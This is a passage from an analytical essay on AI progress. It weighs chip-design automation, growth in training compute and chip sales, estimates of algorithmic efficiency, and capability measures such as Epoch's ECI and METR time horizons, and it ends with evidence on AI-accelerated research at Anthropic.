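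New chips also compete for limited manufacturing capacity. Kress told investors that customers renewing rentals of Nvidia's Hopper processors in late 2026 agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, although Blackwell had been on sale for almost two years and Rubin had started shipping. If buyers will pay more for old chips, they are evidently short of computing capacity of any kind, and releasing new designs more often does not by itself add capacity.

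### How much AI has shortened chip design

Design and verification are the obvious places for AI to start shortening chip development. The best-known attempt is Google's AlphaChip, which works on floorplanning, the stage where engineers decide where to put a chip's large blocks, such as memories. Good positions keep the wires short, which saves power and lets signals arrive sooner.

Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues introduced the method in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). The software places one block at a time and gets a score at the end based on estimated wire length and crowding. Over many attempts it learns which placements score well, and it can train on earlier chips before starting a new one. The paper reported that the software took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those that take human experts months. Google later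 said it had used AlphaChip on 25 blocks of its Trillium TPU, with wires 6.2 per cent shorter than in the experts' layouts.

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues disputed the result in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They rebuilt the method as far as the published material allowed. In their tests, a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, mostly did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng's team had not trained the method on earlier chips first and had used far less computing power.

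The reply identifies a serious flaw, since learning from earlier chips is the main point of the method. But outsiders cannot repeat Google's own comparison without its confidential TPU designs. AlphaChip is probably useful to Google, but it is much less certain that it beats the best alternatives. The months it saves are in one stage of physical design, and Google has not said that TPUs reach its data centres any sooner as a result.

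Nvidia has reported a larger saving in labour. For each new process node, it has to redraw a library of standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers combine into larger ones. In 2022 Bill Dally said that this used to take about ten people most of a year, and that an AI system running on a couple of GPUs could do 92 per cent of the cells in a few days. Dally presented this as a saving in labour. It would also have saved several months if everyone else had been waiting for the library, but a company can prepare one while other teams are still working on the chip's logic.

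AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, worked on an earlier stage. It uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the best ones. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming TPU, and engineers confirmed that removing them left the results unchanged. This makes the circuit slightly smaller and saves some power. DeepMind reported no reduction in design time and acknowledged that the standard design software would have found the same improvement later.

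In April 2026, Nvidia's Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jensen Huang*, that "today we're limited by the number of engineers", and that AI agents were not yet good enough at using chip-design tools. This supports Yudkowsky's guess that faster computers alone would do little for Intel's engineers, but it also suggests that software able to do the engineers' work could do a lot. Huang expected agents to explore many more possible designs. That could speed up progress by making the chips in each generation better, even if each generation took as long as before.

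AI5's dates give a rough idea of how much time faster design could save. Its schedule runs about 35 months, with 22 before tape-out and 13 after. Taking two months off the design work would shorten the schedule by 6 per cent. Halving the design work would shorten it to 24 months, and eliminating design work entirely would still leave the 13 months after tape-out.

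## Training compute, algorithms and effective compute

The computation used to train leading models has grown much faster than chip speed or price-performance, because developers also buy more chips and run them for longer. Better algorithms have also improved the model performance that a given amount of computation produces, though nobody knows precisely by how much.

### The record of training runs

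In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of notable AI models had grown in line with Moore's law until about 2010 and much faster after that. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts the later growth at about fourfold a year up to 2022, or a doubling every six months. This is one of the clearest accelerations in the records of computing, but it happened in a single step, like the change in the price of computing in the 1940s. It coincided with the start of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, which gave developers a reason to spend more on training.

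The doubling time has barely changed since. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for notable models of all kinds has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months. For the largest language models since 2020, it estimates fivefold growth a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. The 4.4-fold rate lies inside that interval and the samples contain different kinds of model, so these figures don't show that growth is still speeding up.

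Fivefold annual growth in training compute is well supported up to 2025 but partly an assumption after that, because few of 2026's models have public compute estimates. In July 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fivefold growth would have brought the leading run to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Some company may well have trained such a model without disclosing how much compute it used. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute.

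### How much comes from better chips

Training compute is the money spent on a training run multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and that the price-performance of AI chips grows 1.49-fold. Multiplying these gives 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the observed fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for about 24 per cent of that growth (ln 1.49 / ln 5.2) and higher spending accounts for the rest.

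The close match is partly coincidence. The fivefold trend starts in 2020, while the price-performance figure covers only chips sold since 2023, and most of its rise comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Counting machines instead of dollars attributes a slightly larger share of the growth to better chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers over 500 systems, found that the number of chips in leading systems and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. Training compute grew 4.1-fold a year in the same paper, which leaves another factor of 1.6 for longer runs and fuller use of the machines. Faster chips then account for a third of the growth, though the periods again differ, since the supercomputer data begin in 2019 and the 4.1-fold rate is measured from 2010. Runs can't keep lengthening at that rate. A three-month run that lengthened 1.6-fold every year would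 take more than two and a half years after five years of growth, and its chips would be obsolete before it finished.

If the price-performance of chips doubled twice as often as it does now, rising 2.2-fold a year, and spending grew as before, training compute would double about every four months instead of every five. If spending stopped growing and chips kept improving at today's rate, training compute would double only every 21 months. The growth in training compute over the last fifteen years therefore depended much more on rising budgets than on new processor generations.

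### Sales of AI chips

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs did. According to Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold, doubling every 4.6 months. The doubling time has therefore roughly doubled, whereas accelerating progress would be expected to shorten it. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in large numbers.

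The total capacity of all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to an older estimate from Epoch AI. It tripled in 2025. Sales have recently grown a little more slowly, by 2.5-fold a year, and growth in total capacity should slow towards that rate.

A faster-growing supplier doesn't necessarily have fast-improving chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about two million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose about 65 per cent, to roughly 800,000, and a shift to more powerful chips raised the average computing power per chip by about 21 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, better chips again contributed a little over a quarter of the growth.

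Training runs cannot grow fivefold a year forever while chip sales grow 2.5-fold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chip capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents early in 2026. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits. If training achieved 40 per cent of that rate, all these chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a day, and the same run spread over 100 days would occupy about 1 per cent of them. If runs grew fivefold a year and capacity 2.5-fold, that share would double every year, and in under seven years a single 100-day run would need every AI chip in the world.

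Developers would run into trouble long before then, because they also need chips to serve customers and most chips belong to other people. The leading companies have delayed the problem by taking a larger share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled. OpenAI's share is small enough that it could keep outgrowing the world's total for several years, but not indefinitely.

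### Limits on money and electricity

For illustration, if costs rise 3.5-fold a year, a $1 billion training run would have a successor costing $43 billion after three years and $525 billion after five. The companies that pay for data centres already have less room to increase spending than they used to. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to fund any further increase from savings, borrowing, new shares or higher earnings. Large companies can borrow for years, so this is a sign of financial strain but doesn't set a firm limit on spending.

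Electricity use depends on how quickly chips become more efficient. For the best Nvidia GPUs, 16-bit operations per watt have risen about 56 per cent a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year and runs don't get longer, each year's largest run needs about 3.2 times as much power as the last. At that rate, a developer that started with a one-gigawatt run would need over 30 gigawatts three years later. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI computing in the world draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the power used by the state of New York.

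Actual machines have grown more slowly than that. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that each year the power needs of leading systems doubled and their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold. Growth has recently been faster at the largest sites, where Epoch AI finds that record capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Building plans suggest this may not last. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site in November 2026, has capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, a doubling time of about 11 months. An unannounced project could still exceed that. Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, which avoids the limits of a single power connection but doesn't reduce the total electricity needed.

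### Separating algorithms from compute

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than compute because hardly anyone trains models with old methods at modern scale. Researchers have to estimate how much compute an old method would have needed to match a new model. Methods improved while training compute grew, so researchers can easily attribute gains from one to the other.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate them with a regression on 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They compared the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, on three standard collections of text. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that relates loss L to the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

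L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain however large the model, and the other constants come from fitting the data. Most versions left E out because the data were too poor to estimate it. The team then let the effective values of N and D grow exponentially with the publication date, so a newer model behaves as if it were larger and trained on more text. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the growth rates of effective N and D add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

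The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, by this estimate, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The commonly used figure of about threefold a year comes from this result. According to Epoch AI, an update using more data kept the central estimate but widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

Ho and colleagues (2024) also tested whether algorithmic progress was accelerating, by letting the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year. Progress was faster after every cutoff they tried from 2016 to 2020, but usually only slightly. The difference was large only for the 2017 cutoff, the year researchers introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but had too little data to rule out a modest one.

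The regression assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, but their methods differ, and those with the best methods often have the most compute. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the regression, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

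Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different approach. They linked 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single capability score C, and assumed that

C = k·ln F + b

where F is training compute and b is the quality of the model's methods. They estimated k, the effect of more compute, by comparing models of different sizes within each of three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share the same methods, so any difference in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168, and among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

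The estimate of algorithmic progress depends on k, which comes from only 12 models. A smaller k means that compute explains less of the improvement in capability, so algorithms must explain more. Estimating k from Llama 2 gives an annual algorithmic gain of about fourfold, Llama 3.1 gives about twentyfold, and the full range is from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues (2025) were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

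The two papers also measure different things. The regression uses data only up to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Benchmark scores also reflect some later training, including reasoning training, which teaches models to work through a problem before answering. On some benchmarks, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. A higher estimate from newer benchmark data is therefore reasonable, but by itself it is weak evidence that pre-training methods have started to improve faster.

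### Why catching up looks faster

Measuring how quickly developers can match an existing model gives much higher figures. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a score averaged over ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher tracked the smallest training run that had reached it and fitted a line to show how quickly the compute required fell.

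The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. The median is the safer figure because a few extreme values pull the average up. Individual lines ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The 30,000-fold line begins with Grok 3, whose score Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly matched about a week later with much less compute. Extrapolating from such short gaps to a full year gives implausible rates. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the compute for similar performance, which would be a 244-million-fold gain if repeated every month for a year.

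In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, Rohin Shah, a co-author of the benchmark-linking study, attributed the high figures to two large and inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher removed them and the median stayed at 16-fold, so Shah withdrew the claim. His broader criticism still seems right: a method with such scattered results is unreliable. He also thought that developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training compute because they use more computation when they answer. Their forecasts for the following year were still close, with Scher expecting the compute needed for one particular score to fall 20-fold and Shah expecting about 13-fold.

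Catching up is easier partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from and needed only about 3 per cent of the training compute. That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Scher's figure therefore indicates how soon others can match a capability with little compute, but it greatly overstates how much a company training the most capable model yet gains from better methods, so it should not be multiplied by the growth of the largest training runs.

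### Gains that grow with scale

Experiments can avoid some of these problems. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablations, which are tests that remove one component at a time. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the algorithmic improvements tested saved less than half the compute. Combining them with the switch to the transformer made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer. Multiplying the separately measured gains gives 21.7 times. The improvements evidently overlap, so multiplying the gains reported in individual papers exaggerates progress.

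The advantage over the LSTM grew when the team set a harder target. Their transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss but 29 times less to reach a lower one. An algorithm whose advantage increases with compute is scale-dependent. Extending the trend to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the following gains since 2012:

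| Source of the gain | Increase in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7× |
| Other improvements | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

This total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain each year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of it comes from the first two rows, both of which depend on the size of the training run. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over a decade might be 20-fold, less than the 32-fold increase in transistors under Moore's law.

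The measured rate of progress also depends on the method used as a baseline. For example, suppose researchers train ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs trained with the same amount of compute, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Someone using the LSTM baseline would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress for years, even if researchers invented nothing new and only trained larger models.

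These results plausibly explain the historical record, but they rely on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the level in the table. The team acknowledges that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 regression is 6.5 times their total and covers only 2014 to 2023, so the difference in annual rates is larger than the totals suggest.

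Better training data could explain part of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and left it out of their total, judging from other research that it had brought at most a threefold gain. Epoch AI thinks it may matter much more, because developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often artificial text, and OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data. The article's author guesses that total progress, including the later stages of training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The author also doubts parts of this account, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs but are almost six years apart, and at tenfold a year the newer model's methods would have to be about a million times as efficient.

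### Calculating effective compute

If F is training compute and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year, then

effective compute = F × A

If F grows fivefold a year and A grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. It then doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln 15 months, or about every 3.1 months.

The table repeats the calculation with the other estimates of algorithmic progress, keeping the growth in training compute at fivefold.

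| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on one dataset, with an LSTM as baseline | 2.1× | 10.5× | 3.5 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on three collections of text | 3× | 15× | 3.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark score | 6× | 30× | 2.4 |
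| MIRI | Benchmark score that another model has already reached | 16× to 60× | not comparable | – |

The central estimates differ by less than their error margins, and all give doubling times several times shorter than that of Moore's law. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a rounder figure of about tenfold a year. The doubling time is constant in every case.

In the 15-fold case, better chips account for about 15 per cent of the growth on a logarithmic scale, spending for roughly 45 per cent and algorithms for roughly 40 per cent. Faster processor generations would therefore have to improve chips greatly to have a noticeable effect on total growth. Doubling the chips' rate of improvement, as in the earlier example, would shorten the doubling time of effective compute only from 3.1 to 2.7 months.

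Multiplying F by A is always valid for a single model if A is measured at that model's scale, but it is a mistake to multiply their annual growth rates as if they were independent. If an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, part of the threefold gain in efficiency happens only because developers are scaling up, and that part disappears when they stop.

The next table compares two extreme cases. In one, researchers triple efficiency every year, whatever the scale. In the other, they find nothing new, and efficiency rises only with compute F, in proportion to F^0.68. The exponent was chosen so that five times the compute triples efficiency.

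| Annual growth in training compute | Effective compute if efficiency is independent of scale | Effective compute if efficiency depends only on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 15× | 15× |
| 2.5× | 7.5× | 4.7× |
| none | 3× | no growth |

The two cases are identical while training compute grows fivefold a year, so we can't tell from the historical trend alone which is closer to the truth. They differ if growth slows. At 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace of chip sales, effective compute would double every 4.1 months in the independent case and every 5.4 months in the scale-dependent one. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the scale-dependent case better describes the years up to 2023. But it implies that models would stop improving if training compute stopped growing, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's observation that models improved over a year when training compute grew little. Better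 data is the more likely explanation for that year's improvement, and developers may be able to keep improving their data without larger training runs.

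## How capability has responded to more compute

Effective compute has been doubling every few months, but before drawing any conclusion about AI timelines we need to know what each doubling buys. The answer is most precise for loss, a model's error in predicting the next token. As training compute C grows, loss L falls along a power law, a shorter form of the scaling law in the previous section:

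L = E + k·C^(−γ)

E is again the loss that more compute can't remove, and researchers estimate the constants k and γ by training models of many sizes. The shorter form assumes that developers divide compute between model size and training text in the best proportion.

Suppose γ is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible part of the loss by 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Doubling the compute cuts it by 3.4 per cent. Halving the reducible loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute. That increase would take 40 years under Moore's law and about eight and a half years if training compute kept growing fivefold a year.

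Small falls in loss can matter more than they appear to. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If loss falls by 0.1, those probabilities rise by about 10 per cent on average, and the probability of a 100-token passage rises about 22,000-fold. Neither number measures whether the model can now do something useful that it couldn't do before.

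### Thirty years of computer chess

Chess has a much longer record than language models and a widely accepted measure of skill, the Elo rating, which rises and falls with a player's results against other players. In January 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten, writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, presented a chart of chess programs' Elo ratings since the 1980s. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while hardware and chess algorithms both improved exponentially.

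Felten found it very plausible that designing better machines would bring the same diminishing returns, as Thorstad also argues. If so, an AI that improved itself would progress only slightly faster than linearly.

However, Elo is a logarithmic scale. A player rated d points above an opponent has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 of winning. A lead of 100 points gives odds of 1.78 to 1, or a 64 per cent chance, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78. A program that gained 50 points a year for 30 years would have odds of about 5,600 to 1 against its original version. Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* that the odds can also be used to measure strength. On that scale, the same chess record shows exponential growth.

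The odds can exaggerate progress. Lewis points out that the best programs never lose to people, largely because they don't make clear mistakes, and he doubts that this makes them thousands of times better at chess. Elo could also hide progress that matters. Neither scale measures how much sooner better machines would finish a processor design, which we would need to know to tell whether they would shorten processor generations.

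### The Epoch Capabilities Index

General-purpose AI models take many tests, and each test stops being informative once the best models score close to 100 per cent. Epoch AI therefore combines more than three dozen benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using at least four scores for each model. The index assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With α at 1, a model scores 50 per cent when C equals D, 73 per cent when C is one unit higher and 88 per cent when it is two units higher. Fitting all the scores together allows Epoch to compare an old model with a new one that took none of the same tests, as long as other models took some of both.

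The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this does not mean GPT-5 is 15 per cent better. The spacing between scores also depends on assuming the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where nobody can show that the step from 85 to 100 is the same increase in intelligence as the step from 130 to 145.

The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Since then the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026.

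The 6-point average combines two years with different rates of improvement. In Epoch AI's list of scores, Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) is 0.3 points above GPT-4 (March 2023), while GPT-4.5, released a year later, is 11 points above Claude 3 Opus. Non-reasoning models may therefore have been improving almost as fast as reasoning models by the time reasoning models overtook them. The scores are uncertain by several points, so this is only suggestive.

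### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning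 and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and calculated new doubling times for the horizon of the leading models.

| Models included | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

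The full series with the new tasks still uses old estimates for models from before 2023. Doubling every 196 days means growing about 3.6-fold a year, while doubling every 89 days means growing about 17-fold. Both sets of tasks show faster growth in recent years, but how much faster depends on the choice of tasks. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent. METR calculated these doubling times before it corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026.

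The longest horizons are the least reliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. Once a model completes nearly every task, its horizon depends on the few it fails. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in January, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

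METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), but models do worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding.

Horizons are also much shorter in real work than benchmarks project. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark projections with records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from ECI scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

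Part of this gap comes from the people METR uses for comparison, who start each task without background knowledge. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as such outsiders on tasks from METR's codebase. If the same were true at OpenAI and Google, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold.

### One record on two scales

The ECI rises linearly and the time horizon rises exponentially, but they measure much the same progress. By Naam's rule of thumb, a gain of five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. The horizon therefore doubles about every four months if the ECI rises 14 points a year, and every ten months if it rises 6.

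Lewis found a similar relation within METR's own test, where each gain of about 6 percentage points in the share of tasks completed doubles the horizon. He suggests the relation is exponential because people need exponentially more time as a task gets harder for them.

His best example is the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which raised the time horizon from 293 minutes to 719. That gain of 426 minutes was larger than all previous progress combined, but it was only 1.3 doublings. The extra minutes matter to anyone who wants to give AI long tasks, but it is hard to believe that Opus 4.6 was more than twice as capable as Opus 4.5 in general. A chart of time horizons with a linear vertical axis therefore makes progress look more explosive than it probably is. A chart of ECI scores can understate progress, since a model that can do a job may score only a few points higher than one that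 fails at it.

Progress sped up on both scales, which is better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI began growing 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and the time horizon 40 per cent faster that October.

### Chips and the date of the speed-up

If faster processor generations had caused the speed-up in capability, growth in chips or training runs should have accelerated first. The table compares their growth before and after the speed-up.

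| Quantity | Earlier growth | Later growth |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 6 points a year, non-reasoning models | 14 points a year, reasoning models since September 2024 |
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5× a year since 2020 | no clear change |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | about 6× a year in 2023 | 2.5× a year since 2024 |
| AI chips' performance per dollar | 6 per cent a year until mid-2024 | roughly doubling each year until late 2025 |

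Only performance per dollar sped up, and it did so too late to account for OpenAI's first reasoning models, which came out in September 2024. Most of the rise came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose production shipments began in November 2024 at the earliest.

The improvement in chips was also too small to explain the rise from 6 to 14 points a year. If fivefold annual growth in training compute accounted for all 6 points that non-reasoning models gained each year, a gain of 14 points would need compute to grow about 43-fold annually. With spending still rising 3.5-fold, chips would have to become 12 times as cost-effective every year. Their cost-effectiveness actually went from improving by 6 per cent a year to doubling each year, which would add about 2.4 points a year, less than a third of the increase. This calculation assumes that ECI rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. It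 also overstates the chips' contribution, since better algorithms must have produced some of the original 6 points.

The case for the number of chips is stronger. Developers rushed to buy H100s in 2023, and these could have supported many more experiments in 2024, which figures for training compute leave out. But buying more chips is different from getting new generations sooner.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

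Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted later models. For the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, two straight lines described the data best overall, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

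Two straight lines mean progress sped up once and then stayed steady. Several curves that keep bending upward also did well on individual measures, so the data can't rule out continuing acceleration. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty with their long records of computing.

Reinforcement learning is the most obvious explanation. Developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, then adjust the model to favour the reasoning that led to correct answers. This is easiest in coding and mathematics, where the speed-up is clearest. Epoch found no speed-up on the fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML. WeirdML allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. However, its data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

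The results on judgement in METR's November update fit this explanation too. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But we can't judge from poor performance alone whether progress on a task has sped up. We would also need scores from older models.

Reasoning models also use more computation when they answer, because they write out many intermediate steps. Benchmark scores reflect the benefit of this extra computation but usually not the amount used. Faster chips could make long answers affordable, and Blackwell's advantage is especially large for running agents. Chips may therefore have helped sustain the speed-up, even though they didn't start it.

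DeepSeek's models come close to a natural experiment. The company built its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3 and released it less than a month after V3. R1 scores 139.7 in Epoch's list, compared with 133.1 for V3. That 6.6-point gap equals more than a year of progress at the non-reasoning rate, and it required neither a new generation of chips nor a new large pre-training run. However, the gap combines the effects of reinforcement learning and longer answers.

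Lewis suggests, more sceptically, that part of the speed-up comes from the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. METR's test also combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the time horizon starts growing faster near the point where the two sets meet. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would produce the same speed-up. The ECI and the time horizon would then share a flaw, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it seems.

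Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML's steady trend fits his explanation and the reinforcement learning explanation equally well. The DeepSeek comparison is harder for him to explain. The two models came out so close together that a gradual change in the tests can't account for the gap between them, though tests that favour reasoning could exaggerate it.

Reinforcement learning, longer answers and new benchmarks all arrived within months of each other, so scores and release dates cannot separate their effects. A developer could separate them by training copies of one model with and without reinforcement learning, limiting each to short and then long answers, and testing all of them on both old and new benchmarks. To measure the effect of compute as well, the developer would have to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes.

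### AI help with research

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development concerns a later period. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI.

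On Anthropic's version of the ECI, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough and, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, concluded that these might have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it lasted.

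If METR is right, growth in capability has sped up twice in about two years. That would match the premise more closely than anything in the chip records, although the feedback would come from research rather than from processor generations.

Public scores support only part of this. In September 2025, Anthropic's best model on Epoch's list was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 146.9, about 3 points behind GPT-5. By June 2026, Anthropic led the list with Claude Fable 5, which scored 15.6 points higher than Sonnet 4.5. The best score from any other company rose by 11.7 points over the same period, so about a quarter of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors and overtaking them. Naam makes the same objection and adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the speed-up to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

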